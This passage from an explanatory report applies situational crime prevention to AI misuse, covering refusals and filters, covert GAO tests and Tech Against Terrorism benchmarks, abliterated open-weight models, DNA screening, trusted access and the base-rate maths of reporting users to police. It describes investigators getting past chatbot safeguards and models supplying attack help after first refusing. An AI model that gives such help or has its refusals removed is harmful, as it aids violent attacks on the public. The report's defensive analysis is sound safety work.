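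Righetti accepts this but replies that governments and AI companies have to decide anyway. A company that releases a model without a calculation still makes a judgement about how many people would misuse it, and nobody else can inspect that judgement. Readers can inspect his calculation and find that one doubling accounts for nearly half of the increase, or that the attempt rate in the appendix doesn't match the one in the text. A verbal assessment of "moderate risk" could contain the same mistakes without anyone noticing.

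However, experts can use similar models and still disagree, as Righetti notes Matthew Bunn and John Mueller did when they reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. A model can show which inputs experts disagree about, but this is useful only if somebody can study those inputs. Researchers can study laboratory success, but perhaps only agencies with secret records will ever be able to study the rate at which people decide to start an epidemic.

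Splitting a risk into steps can also distort the estimate. People who estimate six factors one at a time may forget that anyone who has passed the first three is unusual, and so multiply too many small numbers. Righetti warned his reviewers about this and asked for an overall judgement as well as the separate inputs. Cox objects to multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence for a related reason, which is that attackers react to their own chances of success. Righetti's adjustments to $O$ and $R$ partly answer this objection by allowing for links between the factors, but he chose the size of each link by hand.

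Another criticism is that the underlying research was too weak to support any calculation. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that a confident answer needs both a sound account of how AI would increase the risk and a robust way to test it. It judged the existing studies to be at an early stage and often speculative. Researchers have since run a much better laboratory trial, which answers part of the criticism by improving the estimate of $L$, but the attempt rate is as uncertain as before.

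The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing assumptions than for determining the level of risk. With the same gain in skill, Righetti's inputs give an increase of 2.4 times or eight times, depending on which of his two attempt rates one uses. A company that tests only its model's laboratory advice can't determine which increase applies, however good the test is.

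## Which AI safeguards does situational crime prevention favour?

Situational crime prevention favours safeguards that an attacker can't avoid by switching to another tool. Refusals by a single chatbot are weak by that standard, because another chatbot may answer the same question. Controls on materials are stronger, because a bomb-maker needs the ingredients wherever the instructions came from. The approach also matches each measure to a specific crime, since a safeguard against a complicated biological attack may do nothing to prevent a stabbing.

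Criminologists devised the five families of prevention for places like shops and car parks, but most AI safeguards fit into them.

| Safeguard | How it prevents crime | Who uses it in 2026 | Main cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Raises effort | Most commercial chatbots | Refusals of innocent questions |
| Removing dangerous training data | Raises effort | Some developers, including Moonshot | A model that knows less about defence too |
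| Monitoring, bans and reports to police | Raises risk | Large AI companies | Loss of privacy, wrongful reports |
| Identity checks and trusted access | Raises effort and risk | Some developers, for sensitive work | Paperwork, exclusion |
| DNA screening and material controls | Raises effort at a later step | Many DNA suppliers, sellers of some chemicals | Delays and extra checks |
| Discouraging violent talk | Reduces provocations | A few chatbots do it consistently | Limits on dark fiction |

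Companies also try to remove excuses by publishing rules against harmful use, but someone planning a murder probably already knows it isn't allowed.

### Refusals, filters and missing knowledge

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and some add filters, separate programs that block harmful messages and answers. In early 2025, Anthropic tested such filters against automatically generated jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The filters cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24 percent. For a narrow set of topics, a company can therefore make jailbreaks much harder with only modest inconvenience to other users.

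How much crime refusals prevent depends on how hard the rest of the crime is. Under Klempner and Righetti's dropout rule, if refusals add four hours to a plan that takes 500, fewer than 1 percent of people would give up as a result, but if they add eight hours to a plan that takes eight, half would. Refusals should therefore deter impulsive people most, if they need an answer at all.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, since a model can't be tricked into revealing what it never learned. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company said it had made the model worse at hacking. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent.

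The removal lowered the model's score on the test from 90.5 to 81 percent, which doubled its failures. But the previous model had scored only 33 percent, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the gain from one model to the next. A hacker who switched to the new model would still get a lot more help than before. Much of what makes a model good at hacking is probably general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Removal may work better for biology, where some of the dangerous knowledge is more specialised, though a user could still supply the missing documents or train the model further.

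Leaving knowledge out of a model mainly burdens defenders. A security engineer who wants to test her own company's network also gets the less capable model, and she can't apply for an exemption because the knowledge isn't in the model.

### Two tests of chatbots

In 2026, investigators and researchers tested how well refusals hold up. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring and described the tests in its November report, *Artificial Intelligence*. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators randomly assigned each chatbot one of two scenarios, an attack with explosives or an attack on the electricity grid, and tested it once.

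All four chatbots' safeguards reacted, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. Each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible after doing its own research and consulting experts. The four companies told GAO they had since improved their safeguards.

The test is good evidence that a persistent person could get past the safeguards of the time. It can't rank the chatbots or show how often an attempt would succeed. If each attempt had a 47 percent chance of success, four out of four would still succeed about 5 percent of the time ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$). A real attacker would also have set off the same safeguards and left a long record of incriminating messages, which the company could see if it was watching.

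*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports the July results of a much larger test by Tech Against Terrorism, in which 27 models answered almost 2,500 prompts. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds, and 57 percent were full refusals. In another 15 percent, the model began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway.

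By October the organisation had tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* explains that a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100.

| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 27 | More than 130 |
| What the main figure counts | Responses | Models |
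| Main result | About a third gave usable help | Three in five failed |
| Models with their safeguards removed | Two complied with 89% and 100% of requests | All failed |

The two main figures measure different things, so the increase from a third in July to 60 percent in October does not show that safety got worse. The October standard is also very strict. A model with a 1 percent chance of giving a complete answer to each mass-casualty prompt has a 63 percent chance of failing within 100 prompts ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). That may be the right standard for a model with hundreds of millions of users, since they will send at least that many such prompts, but "failed" covers both a model that lapses once and a model that answers every prompt.

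In the July results, models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about blades, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* that safety work needs to match how extremists actually use AI, and these gaps are a good example of why. Some of the gaps matter more than others. Refusing to help with explosives could prevent some attacks because explosives are difficult, but refusing questions about knives will prevent few because almost anyone can use one. The gap on firearms is more worrying, because difficulty getting guns seems to have limited the harm that European attackers did.

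### A harmful answer isn't proof of uplift

A harmful answer gives someone uplift only if it is correct, they can use it, and they couldn't or wouldn't have got the same help elsewhere. GAO found that the information in its plans wasn't new, but said the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, investigators would also have to time people planning the same attacks with a search engine.

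Tech Against Terrorism compared models' answers with what a competent person could find online in a similar time, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on the July results. Its researchers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches, compiled the findings, and graded the difference between them and the model's answer. On questions about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available online.

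This is better than counting every harmful answer, but it compares texts, not what people can do with them. A benchmark would have recorded as harmful many of the answers that beginners got from AI in the 2025 laboratory trial, yet those beginners did no better on the main outcome than beginners without AI.

Benchmarks can also miss uplift. Someone who asks why a routine laboratory technique keeps failing sounds like any student, so a model will answer, and the answer may be what someone working on a dangerous project most needs. *Guardrails Under Test* adds that a chatbot that withholds instructions can still settle a user's doubts or treat the project as serious, and that this encouragement adds up over a long exchange. This effect concerns motivation more than capability, and single questions can't test for it. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving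 Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that comes closer to testing for it by simulating whole conversations.

### Do refusals only move misuse to other models?

An attacker refused by one chatbot can try another. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports a separate test in late 2025 in which chatbots gave actionable help about three-quarters of the time on average. Two helped almost every time, while Claude discouraged violence in about three-quarters of cases. With gaps that wide, finding a more helpful chatbot takes no technical skill.

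Open-weight models are a more lasting problem because developers can lose control of them after release, even if they did everything right beforehand. Users can alter these models so that they no longer refuse requests, which researchers call abliteration. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in the October tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 after abliteration.

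Such models are easy to find. WYSU (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, listed over 6,000 abliterated ones, up from about 600 in 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used machine learning to identify more than 11,000 models without safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 pages on Hugging Face promoting such models in September 2026. These counts use different definitions, so they don't form a trend. They also measure supply, and are weak evidence of how many people use the models or what for.

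Suppose that a refusal stops a group of people from getting help from one chatbot. Let $d$ be the share of them who switch to another model, and let $r$ be how useful the substitute is to them, on a scale where 1 means as useful as the original. The share of the chatbot's harmful help that the refusal prevents is then

$$1 - d \times r$$

If half of the users a model refuses switch to an open-weight model that is 60 percent as useful, the refusal prevents 70 percent of the help they would have received. If open-weight models become just as useful, the refusal prevents 50 percent, and if everyone then switches, it prevents none.

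Displacement is therefore incomplete when some people don't bother to switch or when the substitute is worse. Both have been true so far for at least some users. The forum users in Hughes and colleagues' study found open-weight models much less useful. Abliteration can also damage a model's performance, and the largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi site announced K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", meaning roughly three trillion parameters. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that this hardware obstacle would disappear if somebody ran an abliterated version as an online service.

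Cybercrime provides clear evidence of displacement. The hacker in Taiwan turned to models without safety training after commercial ones mostly refused to help him, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites research showing that criminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models. The evidence for terrorism is thinner. Kitson writes that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of extremist organisations using models with their safeguards removed, apart from one extremist chatbot. Nearly all the attackers and former Boko Haram members whose AI use is publicly known used ordinary commercial chatbots.

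*Guardrails Under Test* draws a more pessimistic conclusion from what is known about terrorists' preferences. If they prefer tools that are cheap, accessible, simple and easy to adapt, an abliterated model on a private computer is close to ideal, and no company can monitor it or cut off access. This is plausible for an organisation with a competent technician, but for a lone teenager, opening an app is simpler than setting up a model, and the app will often answer anyway. Terrorists may have used few abliterated models because commercial chatbots were helpful enough. If so, better refusals by those chatbots would increase $d$.

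British steering locks protected new cars, so some thieves stole older ones instead, but the older cars eventually wore out. Downloaded models remain usable, and new open-weight models keep getting better, so $r$ will probably rise. Refusals may be worth having mainly because they allow time to put other safeguards in place.

Displacement also has a drawback that the formula leaves out. A person who switches to a model on his own computer no longer leaves a record with a company that might notice him. If monitoring would have led to his arrest, a refusal that drives him away could do more harm than good.

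Websites that host models are what Eck calls place managers, and they can increase the effort needed to find an abliterated model. Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that many others remained. Tech Against Terrorism would rather governments and companies limit the spread of altered versions than ban open models. Taking down a page can make new copies harder to find, though it can't delete the copies people already have. Researchers and novelists who use uncensored models for legitimate work would also lose easy access.

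### Who is asking, and what they need next

In the July benchmark, models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher, though the technical content was the same. Anyone who means harm can make that claim, and a genuine researcher who makes it still has a good chance of being refused.

Under trusted access, a developer gives its most sensitive tools only to people who have shown evidence of who they are and why they need them, rather than relying on their claims. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, for example, verifies people who do defensive security work. Prevention researchers would classify this as both controlling tools, which raises the effort an offence takes, and reducing anonymity, which raises the offender's risk of being caught.

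Nobody has good evidence yet on how many attacks trusted access prevents. In principle, trusted access suits dangerous capabilities that few people need, because the checks then burden few people. Its main weakness is that insiders can pass the checks. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed any reasonable check, so developers should keep monitoring users after verifying them.

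Another approach is to block something else the attacker needs, without changing the AI system. A refusal closes one route to one step in the crime script, knowing what to do. Controls on materials can close every route to a later step, and they work equally well whether the attacker learned from Claude, a model with its refusals removed, or a library book. They also remain useful as open-weight models improve.

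Precursor controls do this for some explosives. In biology, many companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check the customer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, follow a common protocol, but screening has been mostly voluntary. In 2023, researchers at MIT placed disguised orders with 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. A beginner might have raised more suspicion than these experts did, but the result suggests that screening often fails at its purpose, which is to catch people trying to get past it.

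Even if most suppliers screen perfectly, buyers can be displaced to those that don't. Suppose that 90 percent of suppliers screen perfectly and a buyer tries up to ten at random. If nobody reports the refusals, the buyer has a 65 percent chance of finding a supplier that doesn't screen ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). If the first refusal led straight to an arrest, the chance would fall to 10 percent, because the buyer would have to start with a supplier that doesn't screen. Refusing a buyer raises the effort needed, and reporting the refusal also raises the buyer's risk. The same is true of an attacker who tries one chatbot after another.

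Screening orders for synthetic DNA means longer waits and occasional paperwork for legitimate laboratories, especially when they work with relatives of dangerous organisms. Screening affects far fewer people than a filter on a public chatbot does. But it helps only against attacks that need synthetic DNA, and material controls generally do nothing about attacks with knives and cars.

### The AI company as guardian

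Lone attackers often tell someone about their plans, and some now tell a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot can therefore act as a guardian before the intended victims know they are in danger. It may see months of planning, whereas a guard at the target has a few seconds to react. OpenAI had eight months to act before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but according to Digital Public Square it didn't contact the police, despite recommendations from its safety team.

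Companies already monitor for misuse and ban accounts. Anthropic banned hundreds of accounts used for hacking in one year, which shows that monitoring finds misuse. It doesn't show how much harm monitoring prevents, because a banned user may open another account or move to another model.

An AI company is also an unusual guardian. It knows what a user typed, but it may not know his real name, whether he owns a gun, or whether he has been writing horror stories for years, all of which a relative might know. The company can't visit him or take his weapons away, so it can mainly help by alerting somebody who can. It also has reasons not to look too closely, because reviewers cost money and customers don't like surveillance.

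### A million false alarms

Even an excellent detector will mostly flag innocent people, because there are so few attackers. Suppose that a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are really planning an attack this year. A detector catches 99 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everybody else. It flags 990 attackers and about a million other people. The chance that a flagged user is an attacker is

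$$P(\text{attacker} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{990}{990 + 999{,}999} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. For half of the flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent user in a million.

The 99 percent is also a generous assumption, because the detector can only catch attackers who type something revealing. If three in ten do, it catches 297 attackers and still raises the same million false flags.

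A company can have human reviewers check what the detector flags. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing a million flags takes about 167,000 hours, or roughly 85 people working full time for a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. Accurate review is harder to achieve. The table compares two invented standards for reviewers. Under the loose standard, they pass on 90 percent of the real attackers and 1 percent of the others. Under the strict one, they pass on 50 percent and 0.05 percent.

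| Group | Attackers | Other people | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 990 | About 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Reported under the loose standard | 891 | About 10,000 | 8% |
| Reported under the strict standard | 495 | About 500 | 50% |

Real reviewers would probably do worse, because the innocent people the detector flags are the ones who sound most like attackers, such as novelists, angry teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts. The strict standard spares about 9,500 innocent people a visit from the police, but misses 396 attackers who would have been reported under the loose one.

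### When should a company tell the police?

The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let $b$ be the expected benefit of reporting a real attacker and $c$ the harm of reporting an innocent person. Reporting does more good than harm when the chance $p$ that the user is an attacker satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

Suppose preventing an attack is worth 10,000 wrongful reports, and police prevent one in ten of the attacks that companies report. Then $b$ is 1,000 times $c$, the threshold is 0.1 percent, and the company should report nearly everyone the detector flags. But a million reports would overwhelm the police. If that cut their success rate to one in a thousand, $b$ would be only ten times $c$ and the threshold would rise to 9 percent. So to choose a sensible threshold, a company needs to know how many reports the police can handle and whether its past reports helped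 prevent attacks.

At the time of the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's threshold was a "credible and imminent" risk. Requiring imminence made it strict, because most lone attackers prepare for months and a plan can be credible long before it is imminent. A company that waits for imminence gives up much of its advantage over other guardians. It would be better to judge how specific the plan is, whether the person has the means, and whether the talk is escalating, and to treat a near date as a reason to act faster.

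Companies also have options between doing nothing and calling the police. After a weak flag, the chatbot could stop playing along with a violent fantasy and suggest talking to someone, which would barely inconvenience an innocent user. A stronger flag could go to a trained reviewer. For simple attacks, these responses may be more useful than refusing to give instructions, because the attacker needs no instructions and might still change his mind. There is no good evidence yet on how often a chatbot can persuade anyone to stop.

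These measures require companies to read or scan private conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and suicidal thoughts, and some would stop if they expected to be reported to the police. A person with violent thoughts who stays silent may be more dangerous than one who talks. Police under a repressive government may also want companies to report dissidents. Narrow written criteria, prompt deletion of data that no reviewer has acted on and regular outside audits would reduce these harms, but they wouldn't remove the intrusion.

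### Is it fair to restrict everybody?

Critics of situational prevention have long objected that it treats everyone as a suspect. This objection is especially serious for AI, because monitoring a chatbot means monitoring a billion people to find a thousand malicious ones. The usual reply is that people accept small burdens for safety, such as luggage checks at airports. That reply is fair for data removal or DNA screening, which don't involve anybody's private life. It is less convincing for monitoring, because conversations with a chatbot can be more private than the contents of a suitcase. A society might therefore reasonably prefer controls on materials even where monitoring would catch more people.

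Critics also say that changing situations leaves the causes of crime alone. Supporters answer that a lock works immediately while social reform takes decades, and that both can be done at once. That answer works well for burglary. But motivation seems to be the main limit on the number of simple attacks by lone actors, so money spent on blocking instructions could be wasted if it comes out of the budget for helping people drifting towards violence.

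Restrictions also tend to favour people who are already well placed. Trusted access is easy to get for a professor with a university email address and hard for a self-taught security researcher in Lagos, who may do equally valuable work. Developers can reduce this unfairness by accepting more kinds of evidence, allowing appeals and restricting as few functions as possible. But every exception for legitimate outsiders also gives an attacker another way to pose as one, so any check will remain somewhat unfair.

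Private companies would also take on some of the work of the police, with less accountability. Someone wrongly reported may never learn why an officer came to the door. Supporters can reply that companies already make these decisions in private, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2025, and that laws on reporting would at least make the rules public. That is a good argument for legislation, provided the law also lets people challenge a report and doesn't simply punish companies for reporting too little. A company that faces lawsuits only for the attackers it misses will choose the loose standard and report more innocent users.
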